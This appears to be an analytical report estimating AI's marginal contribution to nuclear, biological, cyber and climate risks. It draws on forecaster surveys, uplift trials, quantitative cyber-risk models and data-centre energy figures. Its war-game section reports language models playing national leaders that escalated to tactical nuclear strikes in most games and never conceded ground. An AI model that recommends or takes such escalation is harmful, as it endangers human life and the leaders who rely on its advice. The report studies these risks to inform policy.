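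False information about a crisis can also lead a leader to make the wrong decision. Experts might expose a convincing fake video of a president announcing mobilisation within an hour, but missiles can arrive in thirty minutes. Rethink Priorities lists a degraded information environment as a separate path to nuclear war, because leaders might launch weapons they would not have launched with full information. Secure lines between leaders would help whether the falsehood came from AI or a human forger. The median expert in the survey thought that a crisis communications network joining all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, more than any other policy on the general list.

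Rethink Priorities also considers autonomous weapons with conventional warheads. One might attack the wrong target and start a conflict that escalates. Such weapons might also make one side's army so much stronger that the weaker side comes to rely on its nuclear weapons.

Automating the nuclear weapons themselves is an older idea. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if its leaders were dead. The system watched for a nuclear attack, and if it could not reach the Soviet leadership, it passed authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer. In principle, this guarantee can calm a crisis, because leaders who trust it have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

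Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use of automation, to back up a nuclear threat. In their experiment, members of the British parliament and the public read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO countries came to its aid. Such a threat is normally hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. When they read that Russia had automated the threatened attack, respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down.

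Automation can make a threat both more effective and more likely to end in war. Suppose, using invented figures, that NATO defies an ordinary threat 90% of the time and Russia then carries it out 1% of the time, so the chance of a nuclear attack is 0.9%. If automation makes NATO defy the threat only 40% of the time, but the system then launches in half of those cases, the chance rises to 20%. A government that judged the automated system only by how often its enemy gave way would consider it a success.

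The experiment is good evidence that automation could tempt governments, but not that any government will adopt it. The respondents read about an imaginary crisis, whereas a prime minister in a real one would have advisers, allies and much more to lose. Only part of the danger from automation comes from AI, because Dead Hand shows that a state can automate much of its retaliation with Cold War computers. Modern AI would add to the danger mainly if it made governments confident enough to build such a system, or let the system respond to a wider range of events.

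### What happened when AI models played a nuclear crisis

The most widely reported evidence on AI and nuclear war comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which language models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

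Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win if neither had already won outright.

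The press reported that the models went nuclear in 95% of games. Payne reports that in 95% of games both sides made at least a nuclear signal, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. He also reports that in 95% of games models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. Both percentages come to 20 of the 21 games, and both fit the results for each model, so the 95% covers nuclear use as well as threats. In one exception, a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went further than signalling.

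| Model | Times it played | Made nuclear signals | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 14 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 2 |

A game that a model plays against itself counts as two appearances. Nuclear use made up a much smaller share of moves than 95%. Payne lists 28 moves, out of about 650, that used or threatened to use nuclear weapons at the tactical level or above, but the list excludes moves on a game's last turn.

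Strategic nuclear war, an attack on the enemy's capital and cities, occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, but random accidents built into the game turned both moves into strategic nuclear war. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only escalate and happened only at nuclear levels. Real accidents can also make an attack fail.

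Other rules also encouraged escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Threats against cities had full value only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". Under these rules, using a tactical nuclear weapon was often a sensible way to win.

The models played differently under the same rules, so the rules do not fully explain their behavior. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be in another, but acknowledges that the deadline games also had different stories. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding ground, even when losing.

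No humans played Payne's war game, so its result has no human baseline. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) accepts a headline's claim that the models were "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts", but Payne's experiment can't support that comparison. Real leaders have avoided nuclear war since 1945, but people playing a game with nothing at stake might also have used nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier war game by Lamparth and colleagues that included national-security experts. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', but that game had no nuclear options.

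Jensen and colleagues' own test produced very different results. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Both studies tested GPT-5.2.

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves. If each move had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would contain at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the rules, scenarios and models.

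Small changes also alter the models' answers. In Jensen and colleagues' test, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. This instability is a good reason not to rely on a model's advice in a crisis, but also means no single percentage describes a model's tendency to escalate.

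Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison either. To measure AI's marginal effect, researchers would need to give the same crisis scenario to one group of officials with an AI adviser and another without one, then see which group escalated more.

### The size and direction of AI's contribution

The closest thing to an estimate comes from the only AI policy in the survey by Williams, Karger and colleagues. Under this policy, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would agree on how to assess AI in nuclear command and suspend the use of high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. The median absolute reductions by 2045 were 0.5 percentage points for experts and 0.04 for superforecasters. No one whose answer was analysed expected the policy to raise the risk, and 22%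 of experts expected no effect.

Those figures may understate the harm from AI, because the policy leaves out four nuclear-armed states and all uses of AI outside nuclear command. They may also overstate it, because agreeing on a shared framework could itself help relations between the five countries. Since the policy would suspend only high-risk models, the figures don't measure the effect of the safer and possibly helpful ones it would leave in place.

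AI's indirect effects could be just as large. The median expert put the chance of China invading Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and would raise the forecast of a nuclear catastrophe to about 2.3 times its previous level after an invasion. On those figures, if rivalry over AI raised the chance of an invasion from 25% to 30%, the risk of a catastrophe would rise by about 0.4 percentage points, nearly as much as the median expert thought the AI policy would lower it. This calculation is as crude as the one for mistaken launches, but it supports Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's view that relations between states deserve the most attention.

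AI could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. The opportunities mostly depend on governments choosing caution, for instance by using faster analysis to give leaders more time, while several of the risks could arise from competition and haste alone. A modest increase in the risk of nuclear war is therefore more likely than a decrease, perhaps a few tenths of a percentage point by 2045 on the experts' figures and much less on the superforecasters'. AI could still reduce the risk if governments used it mainly to check warnings and verify agreements.

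## How much does AI add to the risk of biological and cyber attacks?

Cyberattacks happen every day, so a baseline for them can start from records of past attacks. Because large biological attacks are very rare, estimates of their risk come from expert surveys and from experiments on how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. (An LLM is a large language model.) Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both laboratory biology and biosecurity, the protection of people from dangerous pathogens. Both groups first gave an unconditional forecast, then new ones assuming that AI had reached certain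 levels of ability by early 2026.

The median expert's first forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the experts were asked to assume that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Assuming some of the other abilities raised the forecast by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

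An increase in the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5% raises the chance of at least one such epidemic over ten years from about 3% to about 14%.

Like the nuclear forecasts, the 0.3% includes whatever the experts expected of AI. Suppose an expert put the chance of AI becoming this capable in time at 10%. The risk if AI fell short, *x*, then follows from the two forecasts:

0.3% = 10% × 1.5% + 90% × *x*, so *x* ≈ 0.17%

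The ability would then add about 1.3 percentage points instead of 1.2. Even the 0.17% figure includes the effect of weaker AI systems, so the survey has no true AI-free baseline.

The experts thought safeguards could prevent most of the increase. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their leading models closed and hard to trick into giving dangerous help, and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders.

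On these figures, AI adds 0.95 percentage points without the safeguards and only 0.1 with them. The 0.1 is probably too low, because checks on orders would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the baseline should fall too. If the baseline fell to 0.2%, AI would add 0.2 points even with the safeguards.

### What happens when beginners use AI in a laboratory

An uplift study tests one part of this risk directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Talent and experience should then be about equal in both groups, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the AI.

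The first such studies tested planning on paper, and one in 2023 found no significant difference between the groups. Later models helped more. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed scored much higher than the internet-only group and made fewer mistakes that would have ruined the plan. Anthropic did not say how many people took part, and a plan that scores well may still fail in a laboratory.

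Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The 77 people in the AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

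Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other measurements suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% of people grew human cells, against 55% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

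The chat records help explain the weak result. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about later models, which are far more capable, or about trained biologists, who could spot a wrong answer and already know how to use the equipment.

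### From laboratory skill to epidemics

Before the results of a study on AI and beginners' wet lab skills came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Most expected beginners to do better than they did and AI to help much more than it did.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
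|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |

The same people forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The forecast covered both attacks and laboratory accidents. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median for this group fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

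Since the whole risk is 0.2%, AI can account for at most 0.2 percentage points. That is far below the 1.2 points from the first survey, and the slightly different definitions of the event don't explain the gap.

The 1.5% forecast assumed an AI model that could match the top virologists on the test. OpenAI's o3 model could already do this by April 2025, although most of the experts had not expected it until after 2030. If they had meant their answers literally, forecasts should have jumped to about 1.5%. The later survey drew on different people, which may account for some of the difference. But the experts had probably also imagined such a model in a world where AI was more dangerous in general, and the score probably worried people less when it arrived without those other dangers. Answers about hypothetical AI systems are therefore weak evidence of how much risk a real one adds.

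Parry and colleagues also asked what a stronger result in a future trial would mean. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group, the median forecast was 0.7%. A fivefold uplift would thus slightly more than double the risk. One simple way to account for this is to split the risk into a part that rises in proportion to beginners' skill and a part that doesn't:

other risk + beginners' risk = 0.3%

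other risk + 5 × beginners' risk = 0.7%

The solution is a risk of 0.1% from beginners and 0.2% from everything else, such as laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists. If half of the AI group succeeded, up tenfold from 5%, this split would give a total risk of 1.2%, close to the forecasters' median of 1.3%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers are consistent with beginners making up about a third of the present risk.

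They did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Experts had badly underestimated progress on the virology test, so these predictions could easily be too low.

### A baseline for cyberattacks

Two papers of December 2025, mostly by researchers at the risk-management group SaferAI, contain the most detailed attempt to calculate AI's marginal risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the general procedure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of attack, with risk measured in dollars:

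yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

| Attackers | Target | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Smaller firms | Divert payments with deceptive emails |
| One to three criminals | Smaller organisations with sensitive data | Steal data and demand money |
| One to three criminals | Smaller firms | Steal passwords and sell them |
| About ten professionals | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Overload a service until it stops |
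| About ten professionals | Smaller firms | Ransomware |
| About ten professionals | Large firms | Ransomware |
| Leading state-level hackers | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| Leading state-level hackers | Major electricity company | Sabotage |
| A top state's best unit | Weapons manufacturer | Espionage |

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs so that the modellers can see whether AI lets the same attackers target larger victims.

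The modellers chose only scenarios where they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so averaging the nine would exaggerate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

### One ransomware scenario in numbers

In the scenario of ransomware against smaller firms, the attackers are groups of about ten people who rent their ransomware from a larger criminal organisation. To estimate the number of such groups, the modellers first put the known or presumed customers of the main ransomware suppliers at about 700, partly by extrapolating from the 193 that one supplier, LockBit, had at its height. They assumed that 200 of these customers were groups of the right size. Of those 200, they estimated that about 40% would target smaller firms, 40% of those would both lock and steal data, and 29% of that subset would break in through a flaw in the victim's software. That leaves roughly ten groups, with a plausible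 range from one to 40.

The number of attempts was harder to find, because criminals don't report the ones that fail. The modellers made three estimates: 150 attempts a year based on how much work ten people can do, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on how often a group needs a payout to keep going. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds. The modellers gave these baseline chances of success for the steps most likely to fail, assuming each time that the previous step had succeeded. The figures in the last column are invented to show what would happen if AI made each step a tenth more likely to succeed.

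| Step | Baseline | Invented case with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the network | 60% | 66% |
| Run the attackers' software | 50% | 55% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 77% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 71.5% |
| Lock the files | 80% | 88% |
| All five | about 11% | about 18% |

The modellers put the overall baseline chance at about 10%. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would then succeed about 200 times a year. About 30% of victims pay, and the groups hope for about $100,000 each time, so the ransoms would come to roughly $6 million:

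10 × 200 × 10% × 30% × $100,000 = $6 million

In the invented case, the chance of success rises by 61%, because five small improvements multiply. If AI also let each group make 50% more attempts, the total would be about $14.5 million a year, of which about $8.5 million would be AI's marginal risk. These figures include only ransoms, while the modellers also count what victims spend on recovery.

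A calculation like this can look more exact than it is. The low ends of the ranges for groups and attempts give a total of 75 attempts a year, and the high ends give 20,000.

Most of the data come from the last two or three years, before criminals used AI widely. The baseline is therefore closer to the world before AI than to what today's world would be like without it. The difference matters because cybercrime also changes quickly for reasons other than AI. For example, police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, and ransom payments fell by about 36% that year, according to one of the modellers' sources. A model that used the earlier payments as its baseline could make AI appear to have reduced the risk.

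### From AI test scores to changed probabilities

To estimate how much risk AI adds, the modellers linked each quantity to one of two tests of hacking skill. Cybench consists of security puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, then estimated the effect on the ransomware scenario. They assumed that an AI system could solve a certain task and all the easier ones, then estimated how many groups would attack, how likely each step was to succeed, and other quantities. For each answer, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. Each expert made about 50 estimates per round, covering ten quantities and five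 tasks for each test.

The results go into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities affect which others. The arrows run from the test scores to the number of attackers, the success rates and the damage, so entering a new model's scores changes all of these together. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible yearly damage. Using one expert at a time matters because someone who is pessimistic about one quantity may be pessimistic about the rest.

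Turning a test score into a level of ability requires rough approximation. On BountyBench, the best system the modellers knew of had found five of the flaws. Ranked from easiest to hardest, these were the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Those ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so the modellers treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although it had missed 12 of them and found three much harder ones.

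The experts' disagreements in the workshop show what the numbers depend on:

- Some thought AI would bring in new ransomware groups. Others replied that technical skill is not the main barrier, because suppliers want customers with a deposit and a good criminal reputation.
- AI could automate most of the slow technical work, but groups might still limit their attacks to avoid the police.
- A group that does more damage might demand more money, though a small firm can pay only what it can afford.

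Most of these questions are about how criminals behave, which no test of an AI system can settle.

### How much the cyber models show

With the AI of October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for the lone amateur sending deceptive emails. The estimates were significantly higher still with an AI system that could solve even the hardest tasks in both tests. Models have improved so much since October 2025 that these higher estimates are probably the better guide to current risk.

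The estimated risk fell for ransomware against large firms and for espionage. It is tempting to conclude that AI gets in the way of skilled attackers, but at least part of the fall comes from the method. Human experts worked on only one scenario. For the other eight, the modellers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. These simulated experts often gave narrower and more even ranges than the baseline had, and that alone can lower an average. The modellers calculate the mean of a quantity as

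mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

A baseline with a best guess of 10 and limits of 1 and 40 has a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at 10 but narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10. This lowers the estimated risk by about a quarter, although nobody has given a reason to think AI makes attacks less likely.

The simulated experts were also more cautious. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. A human cybersecurity expert checked the simulated estimates for implausible values, which would catch large errors but not a consistent bias towards caution. The modellers advise against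 using the exact figures for decisions.

The models are therefore good evidence about how AI can help attackers and fair evidence that it adds to the risk of several common attacks, but poor evidence about how much it adds.

### Rare events, biased experts and changing attackers

Past data can hardly test the biological forecasts, because even fifty years without a human-caused epidemic of the size in the first survey would be only weak evidence for the lower forecast over the higher one. The chance of fifty such years is 86% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and still 47% if it is 1.5%.

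One response is to borrow methods from insurers, who have to price disasters that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (2025) combines written scenarios with insurance-style underwriting. It quotes a survey for the American government's terrorism insurance programme in which insurers estimate their losses from an imagined bomb that spreads contamination. Insurers know which buildings and workers they cover. This makes the survey a sensible way to estimate how much damage an attack would do, but the likelihood of an attack is still a matter of judgement.

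Estimates of cyber risk are easier to check. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that if a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and real losses don't change, people can see that something is wrong and review the model. A warning that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is much harder to refute.

Experts may also anchor, or stay too close to a number they have already seen. Each cyber baseline had one expert reviewer, who received a finished model and might have produced quite different figures from scratch. The modellers suggest having several experts build separate models and then reconcile them, though this would cost more. Anchoring distorts the total damage estimated with and without AI more than it distorts the ratio between the two. If the baseline number of attackers is twice the true figure and experts scale their answers up from it, both totals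 will be twice too high, and so will the difference between them in dollars, but the ratio will be right.

Some errors in the survey were unrelated to anchoring. One expert gave an estimate a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks.

Attackers change their methods too. The ransomware group Cl0p used to lock its victims' files as well as steal them, but it increasingly just steals them. A model of the older method would miss many of its attacks, so modellers have to keep revising their scenarios. Entirely new kinds of attack, such as an amateur sabotaging a uranium plant, are even harder to model because the baseline number of attackers is zero.

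The most serious omission in the cyber models is AI's benefit to defenders, which they leave out almost entirely on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. That may be true at first, especially for small firms with no security staff. But if AI helped firms fix their software sooner, and this cut attackers' chance of entering a network from 60% to 45%, there would be a quarter fewer successful ransomware attacks. The models also assume that attackers can get around every safeguard on the AI systems they use. Their results are best read as estimates of the risk AI could add if attackers had full access to it and defences did not improve.

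The epidemic surveys avoid this problem in principle because their questions are about deaths, so a forecaster who expects AI to speed up vaccines can give a lower forecast.

### Uncertainty without a single probability

Two forecasters can both put the chance of an epidemic at 1.5% even though one has strong evidence that it is unlikely and the other has almost no evidence either way. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two more numbers to distinguish these cases. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

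Lohn illustrates them with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. Its plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. A reasonable guess at the probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures your ignorance of the other three sides and would close if you saw them.

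For a catastrophe, an expert divides a total of 1 between evidence for, evidence against and ignorance. Lohn then calculates the probability from the first two:

probability = evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against)

With invented figures, two experts who both forecast a 1.5% chance of an epidemic could mean very different things.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
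|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Poorly informed expert | 0.0003 | 0.0197 | 0.98 | 1.5% | about 98% |

A government might reasonably accept the first expert's 1.5% and pay for more research after hearing the second's.

The method has its own difficulties, several of which Lohn acknowledges. Experts still have to put numbers on things they don't know, and they have less practice with belief than with probability. Combining their answers is also awkward. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their combined belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses.

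It is also unclear how to express marginal risk this way. A new AI system might greatly raise the plausibility of an attack, because nobody knows what it can do, while adding no evidence that anyone will attempt one. The marginal risk would then be large if measured by plausibility but zero if measured by belief. Someone deciding whether checks on DNA orders are worth their cost still needs a probability, or at least a range of probabilities.

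Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side. Asking about the evidence would help least with common cyberattacks, which Lohn agrees happen often enough to estimate with ordinary statistics. It would help more with AI-assisted epidemics, where forecasts as far apart as 0.005% and 1% may reflect how little anyone knows.

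## Does AI make climate change worse?

Climate change, unlike a human-caused epidemic, is already under way, and every tonne of carbon dioxide (CO₂) people emit makes it a little worse. Climate change would continue without AI, so AI's effect on it depends on how many tonnes AI adds or removes.

AI affects emissions in three ways. Building and running it takes energy. People also use it for work that lowers or raises emissions elsewhere, such as fitting more wind power into a grid or finding more oil. AI may also change how fast economies grow and what governments do about the climate. Analysts know most about the first effect, although it may be the smallest.

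### The electricity that AI uses

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, also host websites, email and company records. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a 2026 report by Spencer and Singh for the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. The world used 28,600 TWh in total, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of it.

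The IEA's *AI and climate change*, part of its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, estimates that generating electricity for data centres emits about 180 million tonnes of CO₂ a year. That is 0.5% of the 35 billion tonnes the world emits by burning fuel. The estimate excludes emissions from running backup generators, making the chips and constructing the buildings.

AI accounts for only part of these emissions. Spencer and Singh expect data centres with large numbers of specialised AI chips to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, to about 465 TWh. This implies that they used about 150 TWh in 2025, a little under a third of data centres' total electricity use. If they emit as much per unit of electricity as other data centres, they emitted roughly 65 million tonnes of CO₂, or 0.2% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. This estimate is approximate, partly because ordinary servers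 also run some AI.

Data centres would have grown even without AI. In the IEA's central projection, their electricity use rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 945 TWh in 2030. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 460 TWh of growth to AI, but AI-focused centres account for only about two-thirds of it.

Data centre emissions should grow more slowly than data centres' electricity use, because grids are getting cleaner. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts these emissions at around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total. Slides by the IEA (2025) give 500 million if demand grows much faster. On the central projection, data centres would emit about 3.2 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2035. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is that a trillion tonnes of CO₂ warms the world by about 0.45°C, so these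 emissions would add about 0.0014°C.

The projections are uncertain because efficiency and use are both changing fast. According to Spencer and Singh, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use today. But generating a video or running an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. People also tend to use more computing as it gets cheaper, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

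### A small share of the total and a large share of the growth

Data centres use little of the world's electricity, but their use is growing much faster than everyone else's:

share of growth = share of total × (data centres' growth rate ÷ total growth rate)

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Their use grew by 17% in 2025, while total demand grew by 3%, so they accounted for about 8.5% of the growth in total demand (1.5% × 17 ÷ 3).

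The share is far higher in the United States, where data centres used 4.4% of electricity in 2023 (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026, *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*). According to Spencer and Singh, data centres' electricity use rose 22% in 2025, from 183 to 224 TWh. If total American demand grew by 2%, data centres accounted for about half of the growth (4.4% × 22 ÷ 2). *Data Centers Drove Half Of All Growth In US Electricity Use* gives the same proportion, citing the IEA.

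In a country where total demand grew by 6% a year, the same data centres would account for only about a sixth of the growth. They stand out in the United States because other demand had been nearly flat. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid note that American electricity use grew by 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2019.

Growth in electricity demand matters for the climate because it affects which power plants companies build and close. A new wind farm can replace a coal plant if demand is flat, but the grid may need both if demand is rising. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) cites an IEA projection in which renewables provide about 45% of the extra electricity for data centres up to 2035, while gas-fired generation rises by 220 to 285 TWh. The extra gas generation would emit roughly 90 to 115 million tonnes of CO₂ a year. Gas plants can run for decades, so some of these emissions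 would continue even if demand for AI later fell.

AI can make emissions higher than they would otherwise be, even when the total stays steady. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) describes an IEA forecast in which renewables keep emissions roughly flat despite rapidly growing demand. Without AI's extra demand, the same renewables could have replaced more coal and gas, and emissions might have fallen. A before-and-after comparison leaves out that possible reduction, so it would show almost no harm from AI.

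### One data centre with several carbon footprints

There are two main ways to calculate emissions from electricity. The average method divides a grid's emissions among its customers according to how much electricity each uses. The marginal method estimates how much emissions change when demand changes. The *Emissions* page of PJM, the company that runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, defines marginal emissions as those from producing the last megawatt. Wind, solar and nuclear plants usually run whenever they can, so a grid operator often meets extra demand by turning up a gas or coal plant.

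Suppose that a new American data centre uses 1 TWh a year. The national average is about 370 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, according to Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's figures for burning fuel come to about 400 grams for gas and 930 for coal. The same data centre could then have any of these footprints:

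| What the calculation assumes | Grams per kWh | Tonnes of CO₂ a year |
|---|---|---|
| The owner buys clean-power certificates for all its electricity | 0 | 0 |
| The centre takes an average share of the grid's emissions | 370 | 370,000 |
| An existing gas plant meets the extra demand | 400 | 400,000 |
| An existing coal plant meets the extra demand | 930 | 930,000 |
| New plants meet it, 45% renewable and 55% gas | 220 | 220,000 |
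| The centre replaces less efficient server rooms on a gas-powered grid | 400 | −270,000 |

In a coal region, the centre would therefore add two and a half times as much CO₂ as in an estimate based on the national average. The gas figures are also somewhat low, because natural gas is mostly methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and some of it leaks before it burns. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid assume 2.3% leaks, but their combined figure for gas includes almost nothing for this leakage. A leak of that size would add the equivalent of about 100 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, measured by warming over a century.

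The average method suits reports that divide existing emissions among customers, because marginal figures don't necessarily add up to the total. If a grid gets half its power from dams and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, its average is 200 grams. If every customer reported the marginal rate of 400 grams, their reports would add up to twice what the grid emits.

The marginal method works better for making decisions. *One number per hour is not enough* (2026) describes a simulation in which data centres moved work between places to reduce emissions. Total emissions fell only when the moves were based on marginal figures. Moves based on average figures left the total about the same or slightly higher, though they shifted some emissions onto other customers' accounts. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) notes that the Greenhouse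 Gas Protocol, the main standard for company reporting, also calls for marginal rates when an action changes electricity use.

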